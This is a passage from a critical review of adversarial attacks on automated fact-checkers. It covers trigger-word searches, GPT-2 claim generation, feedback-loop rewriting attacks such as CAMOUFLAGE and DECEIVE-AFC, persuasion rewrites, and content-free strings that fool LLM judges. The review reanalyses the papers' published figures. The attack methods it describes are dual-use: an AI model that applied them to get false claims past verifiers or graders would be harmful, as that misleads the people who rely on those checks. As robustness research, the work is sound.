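When "nobody" changes a verdict from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, the verifier may have processed the negation correctly, or it may have relied on the word's association with REFUTES. Only the second is a flaw, and to expose it an attacker needs words that are associated with REFUTES but don't negate the claim.

### The similarity term

Atanasova and colleagues tried to find such words by adding a second model to the search. This model scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. Its loss, L′, is lowest when the claim with the trigger and the claim without it get the top score. The search now picks the word w that minimises

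(e_w − e_a) · ∇L + (o_w − o_a) · ∇L′

The first half is the earlier HotFlip estimate, with g written as ∇L. The second half is the same estimate for the similarity model, which uses different word embeddings, o. The researchers rescaled both losses to run from 0 to 1, then weighted the verifier's loss 0.6 and the similarity model's 0.4. With equal weights, the search tended to stay at its starting point, a blank placeholder.

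In the invented example, suppose that "nobody" would raise the similarity loss by 0.8 and "also" by 0.05. The combined scores are

- "nobody": 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.04
- "also": 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.10

and "also" now wins, although it does much less to the verifier.

The paper describes this step in two ways. In the abstract, Atanasova and colleagues describe the second model as a natural language inference model and say that the search minimises its entailment loss. The method section, results and appendix all describe the similarity model instead. Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), reprints the paper, and its summary repeats the abstract's version.

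The choice between an inference model and a similarity score affects whether claims keep their labels. An inference model learns to distinguish a sentence from its denial, and entailment is directional, as a label-preserving rewrite requires. A similarity score is symmetric and can be high for two sentences that share nearly all their words, even when one denies the other. Supported claims with "never" added in front still scored an average of 4.27 out of 5 for similarity. The term is also only a penalty, so a word that damages the verifier enough can still be chosen.

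### What keeping the label cost

The verifier's F1 in each direction, averaged over the ten best triggers, was:

| True label → target label | No trigger | Verifier's loss only | With similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS → REFUTES | .938 | .060 | .702 |
| SUPPORTS → NOT ENOUGH INFO | .938 | .611 | .717 |
| REFUTES → SUPPORTS | .846 | .749 | .778 |
| REFUTES → NOT ENOUGH INFO | .846 | .715 | .779 |
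| NOT ENOUGH INFO → REFUTES | .817 | .685 | .780 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO → SUPPORTS | .817 | .793 | .821 |
| All | .866 | .602 | .763 |

Most of the attack's apparent strength came from the top row, and most of that disappeared once the search was constrained to preserve meaning. The average F1 loss over all six directions fell from .264 to .103. In the last direction, the triggers did not lower the score, which was .821, slightly higher than without them.

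Even the average F1 of .702 overstates the attack's effect, because it includes the negation "never". That word alone reduced F1 to .048, almost as far as "nothing" had, while the other nine triggers from SUPPORTS to REFUTES average about .775. The paper's text reports only one negation among the 18 best triggers on the new list, but the appendix reports two, "never" and "didn" (a fragment of "didn't"). After "never", the most damaging words were "always" (.299), "only" (.562) and "every" (.637), each of which can make a claim stronger than the evidence supports. "Also" and "about", which could hardly affect a label, lowered the F1 on refuted claims only to about .77, from .846 without a trigger.

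It is unclear how much of that remaining drop is due to the search. Any stray word at the front of a sentence might confuse a verifier a little, and Atanasova and colleagues report no comparison with random words. No one judged by hand whether the claims kept their labels after triggers were attached. The evidence that they did is a rise in average similarity from 4.59 to 4.79. That score comes from the same type of model that guided the search, so some rise was to be expected.

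An attacker who wants a false claim to pass needs to change the verdict from REFUTES to SUPPORTS. The best single words for this lowered F1 from .846 to .749, or to .778 with the similarity term. But F1 falls with any wrong verdict, not only the one the attacker wanted. "Every", for example, has exactly the same score on the lists for SUPPORTS → REFUTES and SUPPORTS → NOT ENOUGH INFO. Some of the refuted claims that the verifier got wrong may therefore have been labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. As on SNLI, the attacks were better at making true claims fail than at getting false ones accepted.

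### Writing a claim around the trigger

A claim with an unconnected word added to the front reads unnaturally, whatever its label. Some researchers have therefore looked for triggers that read more naturally. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) was an early example, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) applies the approach to sentiment analysis models. Atanasova and colleagues instead kept their single-word triggers and generated new claims that contain them.

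The researchers trained a separate copy of the smallest version of GPT-2 for each of the three labels. Each training example consisted of five comma-separated words, a piece of evidence, and a FEVER claim about that evidence, in that order. One of the five words came from the claim and the other four were random, so GPT-2 learned to use whichever word fit the evidence and ignore the rest. To produce an adversarial claim, the researchers filled all five places with triggers, added a piece of evidence, and had GPT-2 write the claim.

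One prompt contained the words "foreign", "biggest", "major", "every" and "friends" along with the sentence about Cyprus, and GPT-2 used "major". Another contained "phys", "incarn", "not", "occasionally" and "something" along with the evidence that Kamala Harris defeated Sanchez by 61.6% to 38.4%. GPT-2 generated "Kamala Harris did not defeat Sanchez, 61.6% to 38.4%."

The second claim contains a negation, but this is no longer a problem because there is no original claim whose label it could change. The claim only has to be refuted by the evidence, and it is, so the verifier's mistake is real. The mistake is also odd for a model that reacts so strongly to negations elsewhere.

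The method needs a way to ensure that each new claim has the label it was written for. Niewiński and colleagues, who had used GPT-2 in a similar way for the FEVER 2.0 contest, relied on two linguists for this. Atanasova and colleagues used an automatic filter, which discarded any claim that contained no trigger or that an inference model labelled differently. They had trained this model on SNLI, a dataset in which the word "nobody" almost guarantees a contradiction. The filter could therefore keep a claim written to be refuted because it contains such a word, even if the evidence does not refute it.

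### How badly the verifier did

The researchers generated 312 claims, half with triggers from the original search and half with triggers from the search that included similarity. Two annotators rated each claim's quality from 1 to 5 and assigned its true label.

| Claims | Average quality | Verifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original FEVER claims | not rated | .866 |
| Generated, verifier's loss only | 4.33 | .534 |
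| Generated, with similarity term | 4.63 | .635 |

Most of the claims were thus coherent English, and the verifier did far worse on them than on ordinary claims. The paper reports falls of 38.4% and 23.8%. The first figure matches the table to within rounding, since (.866 − .534) ÷ .866 = 38.3%. The second does not, since (.866 − .635) ÷ .866 = 26.7%. In points, the second fall is 23.1, which is the figure Atanasova gives in the thesis's summary, though the reprinted chapter still has 23.8%. The error slightly understates the attack's effect.

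Atanasova and colleagues also compare their claims with the adversarial claims from the FEVER contest. The verifier did about equally badly on both sets, with reported F1 scores of .600 and .644. Their wording implies that the lower score is for their own claims, but in the next sentence they write that the contest's claims hurt the verifier more. Neither score matches those in the table above.

The cause of the verifier's errors is less clear. The triggers may be responsible, and the 10-point gap between the two generated sets suggests that the choice of words had some effect. But the verifier may also have erred because a language model wrote these claims, whereas it had learned from claims written by people. Separating the two causes would require a third set, written by GPT-2 around ordinary words, which the paper does not include. The sets are also small, and one has only 28 refuted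 claims, so a single verdict changes the share of those judged correctly by more than three points.

### Whether the claims had their intended labels

According to the annotations, many of the claims did not keep their intended label, although the paper's title calls them label-cohesive and Atanasova's thesis describes them as having preserved their gold label. Atanasova and colleagues compared each claim's intended label with the one the annotators settled on, and found a macro F1 (the average over the three labels) of 58.9 out of 100. It was 56.6 for the first set and 60.7 for the set with the similarity term. F1 is not a simple percentage of claims, but these scores suggest that roughly four claims in ten had the wrong label.

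The counts in the paper's results support that reading. Each set was meant to have 52 claims per label. The numbers reported for each label are quite different, and are almost certainly the annotators' verdicts:

| Label | Intended, per set | Found, verifier's loss only | Found, with similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 52 | 39 | 67 |
| REFUTES | 52 | 32 | 28 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 52 | 85 | 61 |

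The claims meant to be refuted, which are the ones a spreader of falsehoods would need, kept their intended label least often. In the second set, the evidence can have refuted at most 28 of the 52, so at least 24 had the wrong label. The similarity term improved label accuracy overall but not for these claims, since the evidence could have refuted as many as 32 in the first set.

These counts imply that the researchers scored the verifier against the annotators' labels. If so, the verifier's errors are real, and mislabelled claims did not cause the drop to .635. The labels that the attack assigned to its own claims can be scored the same way. In the second set, the verifier was, if anything, slightly more accurate than those labels, at .635 against .607. In the first set, the attack's labels were more accurate, at .566 against the verifier's .534.

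This undercuts the paper's main claim to novelty, which is that it automatically produces what the FEVER contest had needed people to select. The claims are written automatically, but two annotators had to judge which ones were fair attacks, and an expert had to settle their disputes. The annotators disagreed often, with a Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like Fleiss's kappa) of only 0.38 for the label.

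The published examples are all claims that the verifier got wrong. In several, the intended label is open to argument, which shows why people disagreed.

- The evidence "Since the 19th century, some Romani have also migrated to the Americas" produced the claim "Romani have moved to the Americas during the 19th century", with the intended label SUPPORTS. The trigger was "during". If the migration has gone on since the 19th century, then some of it presumably took place in that century, and the label holds. But the evidence describes a movement that began then and continued, while the claim can be read as confining it to that century. A careful annotator could choose NOT ENOUGH INFO.
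- The evidence "Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region" produced "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", with the intended label REFUTES. GPT-2 used the trigger "against", and the result hardly means anything. If it means that Uganda opposes the region, the evidence has no bearing on it. If it means that Uganda lies next to the region, the evidence does refute it.
- The evidence that Danny Kallis and Jim Geoghan created the American sitcom *The Suite Life of Zack & Cody* produced the claim that it "was created by someone who never had the chance to work in television". The intended label is NOT ENOUGH INFO. Creating a sitcom is work in television, so the evidence refutes the claim. If the verifier answered REFUTES, it was right.

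The last case repeats the "none" problem in a more fluent form. The claim is grammatical and the trigger ("someone") is harmless, but the language model added a detail that changed the label, and the filter missed it. Later chapters of this research cover label checking as a separate problem.

### Do triggers still work?

The word patterns that made early triggers succeed are still present in inference data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that best indicate a contradiction to a model that sees only the hypothesis. The problem remains when a language model writes the data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises correctly labeled 72% of SNLI's own test pairs and 88% of a set written by GPT-4.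 A small verifier trained on such data could well learn to treat the same words as signs of a contradiction.

In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on four open general-purpose language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 and well behind current ones. They used nine standard benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, but none in fact-checking. Triggers found with the 2019 method raised scores by 0.4 points on average instead of lowering them. A new search method looks for text that makes a model less likely to begin its answer as it normally would. It found one fixed string per model, and these strings lowered scores by 40.2 points on average.

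Triggers of some kind therefore still exist for these models, but most would be poor tools for changing a verdict. Wu and colleagues had annotators sort 250 failures for each model. On Qwen2.5, 88.0% were answers that broke off almost at once, and on Mistral 96.8% were long stretches of irrelevant text. The operator of a fact-checking service would notice either. Only on Llama 3.1 were most failures (61.2%) well-formed wrong answers, and Llama also lost the fewest points (20.5). The researchers searched for triggers separately for each model, so their main results do not support the original worry that anyone could copy one word and use it anywhere.

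*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of strings that work across many models, on a task closer to fact-checking. It studied language models that grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, much as a verifier compares a claim with evidence. It replaced the answer with strings that have no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. These strings are not strictly triggers, because they replace the text instead of being added to it, but an empty answer is wrong, so their correct label is not in doubt.

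On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted such strings as correct 66.2% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5 72B did so 51.4% of the time. The rate was 10.4% for GPT-4o, 0.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 0.7% for Claude 4. These errors change the verdict from false to true, the direction in which the single trigger words of 2019 and 2020 were weakest. They were also easy to remove through training. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty openings, marked as wrong, to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter grader, and the grader no longer accepted any of the strings on the same questions.

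## Language models that rewrite a claim until the verdict changes

Since 2024, researchers have built attacks that adapt when an attempt fails. An attacker who uses a trigger word, by contrast, picks it before seeing the claim and has nothing else to try if it fails. In the adaptive attacks, a language model rewrites the claim, software tests whether the rewrite still makes the same assertion, and a fact-checking system judges it. If the rewrite fails the test or gets the correct verdict, the language model revises it and the process repeats.

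In symbols, the attack looks for a rewrite c′ of the claim c such that

f(c′) ≠ y and valid(c, c′) = 1

within a budget of T attempts. Here f(c′) is the system's verdict, y is the correct label and "valid" is the automatic test of meaning. Persistence alone explains part of the attack's power. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, ten rewrites would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of producing at least one success.

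Repeated rewriting also makes a distorted claim more likely to pass the validity test, because a test that misses a few distorted claims has ten chances per claim to miss one. Cen and colleagues found that language models distort many claims even in a single, unguided rewrite. A rewrite that has changed the correct label is especially likely to change the verdict.

### Attacks that follow the system's scores

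Two attacks from 2024 relied on the target system's confidence scores. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents one of them, XARELLO, which learns from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It replaces one word at a time, choosing from 20 candidates that BERT suggests for each position. The reward is how far a replacement shifts the classifier's probability towards the wrong answer, or 1 if the verdict changes. A neural network learns to predict these rewards, and after training the attack makes the replacement with the highest predicted reward.

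On FEVER claims, the trained attack changed a BERT classifier's verdict for 99.5% of texts, with 7.4 queries on average. The untrained version did so for 86.2%, with 74.1 queries. Results against a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma were almost the same. These percentages cover all texts, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack.

The low query count excludes training. XARELLO went through 3,200 training texts 20 times, making 5 to 25 replacements per text each time, or between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries in total. The success rate may also include texts whose true label changed. Each text combined a claim with its evidence, so the attack could alter either, and BERT's suggestions need not mean the same as the words they replace. Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful examples from a different task, propaganda detection, and found that the attack relied heavily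 on swapping parts of words, which often produced words that do not exist.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes TREPAT, which is closer to the later attacks because a language model writes the rephrasings. The software compares each rephrasing with the original and splits the differences into separate edits, such as "surge in" for "rise of". It then tries the edits on the classifier, keeps the five versions that most reduce confidence in the original verdict, and adds more edits to those. If it runs out of edits, the language model rephrases the best version so far.

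The researchers allowed 50 queries per text, since they estimated that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. The results against a BERT fact-checker were:

| Attack | Verdicts changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK (word replacement) | 30.9% | 46.6 |
| TREPAT, edits applied separately | 44.4% | 33.6 |
| TREPAT, whole rephrasings | 64.4% | 25.3 |

In the XARELLO experiments, which had no such limit, BERT-ATTACK had changed 77.0% of verdicts on the same task, using an average of 147 queries. Replacing single words can work well, but it takes too many attempts to suit a limit like this. Whole rephrasings change more per query but keep less of the meaning. They scored 0.73 on an automatic similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.82 for the separately applied edits. TREPAT also worked on the claim and evidence together, so neither of these attacks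 targets the claim alone.

Przybyła and colleagues deliberately kept TREPAT dependent on the classifier's scores. An operator can see these scores and use TREPAT to test their own classifier, whereas an outsider normally sees only the decision.

### CAMOUFLAGE: learning from verdicts alone

CAMOUFLAGE, the attack by Bethany and colleagues, needs only a verdict of true or false. It uses two agents, both running on the language model GPT-4o. The Attacker Agent rewrites the claim according to a set of instructions, and the Prompt Optimization Agent revises those instructions.

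Each rewrite must pass two similarity measures, a GPT-4o check that the core assertion is unchanged, and a check of grammar and readability. It must also get the wrong verdict from the target system. If a rewrite fails any of these conditions, the Prompt Optimization Agent identifies the failed condition and changes the instructions. For example, if similarity was too low, the new instructions require wording closer to the original. The attack stops at the first success or after ten attempts. After the fifth attempt, the software gradually increases the randomness of the Attacker Agent's output to get more varied rewrites.

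*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026), a reworked version of the paper, illustrates the loop with a political claim. The first rewrite strayed too far from the original. The second was close enough, but the system still judged it correctly. The third passed every check, and the system wrongly judged it true.

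The claims came from LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 statements rated by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Bethany and colleagues removed those that could not be verified and sampled 500 of the rest. They attacked four systems:

- **ICL** is an academic design that shows a language model a few worked examples. Here it used Google Search and Qwen2-VL-72B.
- **Verifact** is an academic design with two agents, here using Google Search and GPT-4o-mini.
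- **ClaimBuster** is one of the earliest automated fact-checkers and finds evidence largely by matching words.
- **Perplexity** is a commercial service with live web search. The researchers used Sonar, its fastest and cheapest model at the time.

The language models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones. The attack success rates were:

| System | Accuracy before attack | Fixed instructions | Revised from last attempt | Revised from all attempts |
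|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71.20% | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% |
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |

The column for fixed instructions shows the results without the Prompt Optimization Agent. The 2026 paper calls this version non-iterative, but it also had up to ten attempts per claim and only lacked the ability to revise its instructions after a failure. Revising the instructions added 10.2 points against ICL, 5.4 against Perplexity, 4.4 against Verifact and 2.0 against ClaimBuster, so most of the attack's success came from a capable language model trying repeatedly.

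Bethany, Choo and colleagues conclude that revision helps most against the most robust systems. The figures fit this only loosely, since Perplexity was the hardest target but revision helped about half as much against it as against ICL. Differences of a point or two may be noise, because each rate comes from a single run. Against ClaimBuster, revising from the last attempt did slightly worse than not revising.

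Neither paper tested more than ten attempts, and they differ on whether more would help. The 2025 version predicts that success would keep rising with more attempts. The 2026 version predicts a gain of less than two points and reports that the attack reached 60 to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts.

### What the 46.92% average conceals

The 2025 paper's main result is an average success rate of 46.92%, the unweighted mean of the four rates in the last column. Without ClaimBuster, the mean falls to (30.35 + 40.34 + 19.95) ÷ 3 = 30.2%.

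Bethany and colleagues report that ClaimBuster often answered "not enough info" to rewritten claims, which they counted as an error because the claims were supposed to be verifiable. They do not report how often, but its published accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from before the attack all match 305 correct verdicts, 194 answers of "not enough info" and one wrong verdict. If ClaimBuster failed in the same way under attack, most of the 97.02% consists of claims it declined to judge. The 2026 paper treats ClaimBuster as a legacy system and leads with the other three.

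The success rates also combine evasion with sabotage. The papers give no breakdown, but the published scores again allow a partial reconstruction. They match a sample of 422 false claims and 78 true ones. The systems had judged few of the true claims correctly, so sabotage can account for only a small number of the successes:

| System | False claims judged correctly | True claims judged correctly | Successful attacks (approx.) | Possible evasion rate |
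|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 328 | 28 | 108 | 24–33% |
| Verifact | 382 | 30 | 166 | 36–43% |
| Perplexity | 402 | 29 | 86 | 14–21% |

The attack succeeded on 86 claims against Perplexity. Perplexity had originally judged 29 true claims correctly, so at least 57 of the successes were false claims that passed as true, or 14% of the 402 false claims it had originally caught. Trigger words had mostly failed to make false claims pass as true, so this result matters more than the inflated average.

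The result is less clear-cut for two reasons. First, Bethany and colleagues reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to two, counting "half-true" as true and "mostly false" as false. These two ratings cover 384 of the 1,957 statements in LIAR-New. A slight change of emphasis in a claim this close to the dividing line could change the rating it deserves as well as the system's verdict. Second, human judges helped to set the similarity thresholds, but nobody has checked the successful rewrites by hand.

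Also, 84.4% of the claims in the sample are false, so answering "false" every time would have been more accurate than ICL or Verifact. A system that leans towards "false" gets many false claims right without finding good evidence against them, and those verdicts may be easy to overturn.

The 2026 paper attributes the differences between systems to how they search, how closely they connect searching with reasoning, and how accurate they were before the attack. Four systems are too few to separate these causes. Verifact was also more accurate than ICL before the attack but easier to fool, the opposite of what the explanation based on initial accuracy predicts.

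### The comparison with word-level attacks

Bethany and colleagues compared CAMOUFLAGE with four older attacks that change characters or individual words: CLARE, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler. The four older attacks' best results were 3.90% on the three newer systems and 26.56% on ClaimBuster.

The older attacks were at a disadvantage because they choose which word to change by measuring how much each change lowers the classifier's confidence, and the target systems did not output confidence scores. The researchers therefore had them use scores from a surrogate, a RoBERTa classifier trained on LIAR, an older set of PolitiFact statements. A word that strongly affects RoBERTa's score may not affect a system that checks claims against web search results. CAMOUFLAGE did not need a surrogate because it learned from the verdicts of the system it was attacking.

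Bethany, Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They argue that most of the advantage must still come from rewriting whole sentences, because the version with fixed instructions used no feedback in its rewriting and still succeeded 14.55 to 35.92% of the time on the newer systems. But that version tried its rewrites directly on the target and stopped when one worked, so it differs from the older attacks in both access to the target and style of rewriting. Separating the two effects would require selecting language-model rewrites using only the surrogate, or selecting word replacements using the target's verdicts.

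The TREPAT experiment is a fairer comparison because all the attacks had access to the target's scores and the same limit of 50 queries. Whole rephrasings changed about twice as many verdicts as word replacement (64.4% against 30.9%). This supports the view that sentence-level rewriting is more efficient, but the advantage is much smaller than CAMOUFLAGE's on the three newer systems, where it succeeded about 8 to 19 times as often as the best older attack. TREPAT's target was also a small classifier with its evidence supplied.

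### DECEIVE-AFC: practising on a stand-in

An attacker may not want to test drafts on the target, since repeated near-identical claims could attract attention. Ou and colleagues designed DECEIVE-AFC to refine claims by trial and error on a surrogate fact-checker, then submit the finished claims to other systems. The surrogate was GPT-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web.

In each round of the attack, a generator writes or revises a claim, and the surrogate returns a verdict with reasons. An evaluator compares these with the verdict and reasons for the original claim, while a "semantic guard" checks that the meaning has not drifted too far. A planner then selects whether to stop, refine the current approach, try a variant of it, or switch to a different kind of rewrite. The generator keeps a record of earlier attempts on the same claim, but the surrogate does not, so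 earlier versions cannot influence its verdict. Each claim gets at most ten rounds.

The planner chooses from three families of rewrite, each aimed at a different weakness:

- **Search.** These rewrites make the decisive evidence harder to find. They use rarer synonyms, describe people or places instead of naming them, add irrelevant background, or spread the key terms across the sentence.
- **Reasoning.** These make the claim harder to compare with the evidence once the system has found it. They add true but irrelevant statements, nested clauses, conditional or speculative phrasing, or double negatives.
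- **Number of steps.** These turn a simple fact into one that takes several inferences to check, for example by identifying a person only through a relation to someone else. The multi-hop claims by Hidey and colleagues for the FEVER contest worked in the same way, but here a language model produces them automatically.

Some of these rewrites could change the claim's true label. Speculative phrasing, for example, can turn a claim that something happened into a claim that it may have happened, which is harder to refute. To check that rewrites kept the original meaning, Ou and colleagues used strict tests during the search and looser tests, backed by human checks, for the final count.

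The attack used 1,642 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset MOCHEG, none of them labelled as lacking enough information. It lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 90.5% to 57.4%, an attack success rate of 36.6%.

That starting accuracy comes partly from looking up existing verdicts. Ou and colleagues note that GPT-4o-search-preview can often find a published fact-check that contains the original claim and its verdict. A rewrite may therefore succeed by making that article harder to find rather than by confusing the model about the facts. The same could be true of CAMOUFLAGE, since PolitiFact publishes its verdicts online and three of the systems searched the web. It is unclear how well these attacks would work on new claims that nobody has checked. There would be no published verdict for a rewrite to hide, but the system might also have less evidence to help it resist a misleading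 rewrite.

### Transfer to other systems

Ou and colleagues then gave the rewritten claims to three other fact-checkers that use language models and web search. HiSS (2023) breaks a claim into smaller ones and checks them step by step. LEMMA (2024) writes several search queries and adds the results to the model's reasoning. DEFAME (2024) chooses which search tools to use and how deeply to search. The paper does not name the language models behind these systems, so it is hard to judge how far the results apply to newer models.

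The baselines were four of the character edits from Mamta and Cocarascu's benchmark. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | HiSS | LEMMA | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECEIVE-AFC | 19.5% | 18.8% | 31.4% |
| Leet spelling | not reported | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| Lookalike letters | 8.5% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Swapped characters | 7.6% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Phonetic spelling | 4.3% | 8.8% | 6.9% |

The rate for leet spelling on HiSS is missing because HiSS often refused to judge the garbled text. DECEIVE-AFC lowered the accuracy of HiSS from 77.5% to 61.9%, of LEMMA from 66.1% to 51.1%, and of DEFAME from 78.7% to 53.7%. With nearly equal numbers of true and false claims, guessing would score about 50%, so LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than chance under attack.

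The transfer to these three systems is the most important part of this result, because the attack never queried them while refining its claims. The rates may understate how well successful rewrites transfer, because the original claim stayed in the test set when DECEIVE-AFC found no valid rewrite. The paper doesn't report how many claims this affected.

The baselines are weak, however. They are fixed types of character edit that use no feedback, while DECEIVE-AFC had up to ten rounds of refinement on a capable surrogate. The paper does not compare DECEIVE-AFC with ordinary paraphrases by GPT-4o, so it does not show how much the planner and its three families contributed.

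The paper again does not report evasion and sabotage separately, but for two of the systems the published accuracy and recall are consistent enough to recover the split. On the surrogate, correct verdicts fell by about 53% for the 817 claims that the paper calls positive and by 22% for the 825 it calls negative. On HiSS, they fell by about 15% and 24%. "Positive" probably means true, in which case roughly a quarter of the false claims that each system had caught got past it after the attack. If it means false, about half got past the surrogate and 15% got past HiSS. On either reading, the attack caused both evasion and sabotage in both systems.

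CAMOUFLAGE's mean of 30.2% on its three newer systems is somewhat higher than DECEIVE-AFC's mean of 23.2% here. The two attacks used different claims, systems and tests of validity, so the difference does not show how much access to the target helps an attacker.

### Newer systems

A brief literature search in early December 2026 found no feedback-loop attack on that year's leading models. The nearest recent test is Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, which studied ordinary rewriting by language models rather than deliberate attacks. They asked 11 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL models, to decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. They had a language model polish each claim in several common ways, such as correcting its grammar or making it sound more cautious,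 or insert a single word typical of machine-written text.

Most models showed no significant loss of accuracy. For Gemma 4 31B, F1 was 0.824 on the original claims and between 0.798 and 0.822 on the rewritten ones. But cautious rewording made all 11 models more likely to answer "supported", whether or not the evidence supported the claim. Gemma 4 31B's average probability of answering "supported" for a refuted claim rose from 0.315 to 0.393. Some increase is reasonable, because a hedged claim asserts less and is harder to refute. Even so, this small shift favors someone trying to evade a fact-checker, and successful CAMOUFLAGE rewrites also tended to hedge.

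We can infer little from these results about how the same models would withstand an attack that searches for their weak points. Wu, Ho and colleagues rewrote each claim once in each way and measured the average effect, whereas an attack with a feedback loop keeps whichever rewrite does the most damage. Leite and colleagues' experiment with persuasion techniques showed how much the average and worst-case effects can differ.

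Commercial chatbots have shown a related weakness. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four models on news questions that contained a subtle factual error, such as the wrong person or date. Models that answered more than 90% of ordinary questions correctly did much worse on these. With six answer options, Grok 4 was right 70.0% of the time and GPT-5 19.0%. The test measured whether models noticed that a question was false, so it was not a label-preserving attack. The results still show that high accuracy on well-formed input does not guarantee robustness to misleading input, and that models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ greatly in robustness.

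The attackers in the published tests are out of date too. CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC both used GPT-4o to write their claims. A current model would probably be better at changing a claim's form while keeping its meaning, so testing newer fact-checkers against the old rewrites would miss any improvement in attackers since 2024.

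## Persuasive rewording that keeps the label but not the exact meaning

Leite and colleagues require only that a rewrite keep the claim's label, so they accept many rewrites that CAMOUFLAGE and DECEIVE-AFC would reject for drifting too far from the original meaning. These include the slogans, appeals to patriotism and vague language common in real disinformation. One false claim included the statement that Steven Horsford retired as majority leader of the Nevada Senate in 2009, the year he took up the post. The slogan version was "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" Both versions are false, but an automatic similarity measure gave the pair only 0.45.

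### One variant per technique

Leite and colleagues started from a catalogue of 23 persuasion techniques that other researchers had compiled from work in computational social science. It has six groups:

- Manipulative wording covers vagueness, repetition and emotionally loaded language.
- Justification covers appeals to authority, popularity, shared values and group pride ("flag waving").
- Distraction changes the subject.
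- Attacks on reputation discredit a person or group.
- Calls include slogans and phrases that shut down discussion.
- Simplification reduces a complicated matter to one cause or two options.

Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote one variant of each claim for each technique. The researchers told it to leave the facts unchanged and keep roughly the same length. They then checked 690 variants by hand and kept 15 techniques, dropping eight that too often failed to keep the label, including every form of simplification.

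They applied these to 6,666 claims from FEVER and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, a later dataset with claims about three times as long and evidence that includes Wikipedia tables and lists. They left out claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, so the verifier could answer only "true" or "false".

### The random and the worst-case attacker

The random attacker picks a technique without knowing anything about the verifier. To measure this attacker's success, the researchers averaged over all 15 variants of every claim. The worst-case attacker can query the verifier and submits the most damaging variant. In the notation of Leite and colleagues, f(x, E) is the probability that the verifier assigns to "true" for claim x with evidence E. The worst-case attacker picks the variant x* with

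- the highest f(x*, E) if the claim is false
- the lowest f(x*, E) if the claim is true.

The worst-case results are upper estimates, because picking the most damaging variant also favours variants whose correct label has changed.

### How far accuracy fell

Leite and colleagues tested three verifiers: RoBERTa and two open language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained all three on ordinary claims from the same datasets. For comparison, they ran six other attacks. Three of these replaced about a tenth of the words with synonyms, put typos in about a tenth of them, or swapped the positions of words. A fourth translated the claim into German and back. For the last two, Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the claim neutrally or made it more informal. Accuracy with gold evidence was:

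| Attack | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | Llama, FEVER | Llama, FEVEROUS | Mistral, FEVER | Mistral, FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .943 | .894 | .903 | .850 | .914 | .886 |
| Synonyms | .845 | .857 | .815 | .821 | .833 | .864 |
| Typos | .869 | .877 | .847 | .829 | .879 | .876 |
| Swapped words | .929 | .894 | .867 | .842 | .883 | .883 |
| Back-translation | .922 | .885 | .879 | .843 | .891 | .879 |
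| Informal style | .901 | .875 | .873 | .842 | .890 | .879 |
| Neutral paraphrase | .912 | .882 | .867 | .838 | .876 | .881 |
| Persuasion, random | .764 | .726 | .761 | .765 | .760 | .765 |
| Persuasion, worst case | .164 | .250 | .127 | .354 | .150 | .216 |

Random persuasion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 17.9 points on FEVER and 16.8 on FEVEROUS. Neutral paraphrases by the same language model lowered it by 3.1 and 1.2 points, so most of the damage must come from the persuasive wording. The claim in the paper's introduction that persuasion is more than twice as harmful as earlier attacks holds on FEVEROUS but not on FEVER, where the drop was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as the drop from synonyms, the strongest of the six earlier attacks.

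The worst-case row cannot be compared fairly with the other attacks in the table, which each had a single try per claim. Without results for the worst of 15 neutral paraphrases, it is unclear how much of the collapse is due to persuasion and how much to having many attempts.

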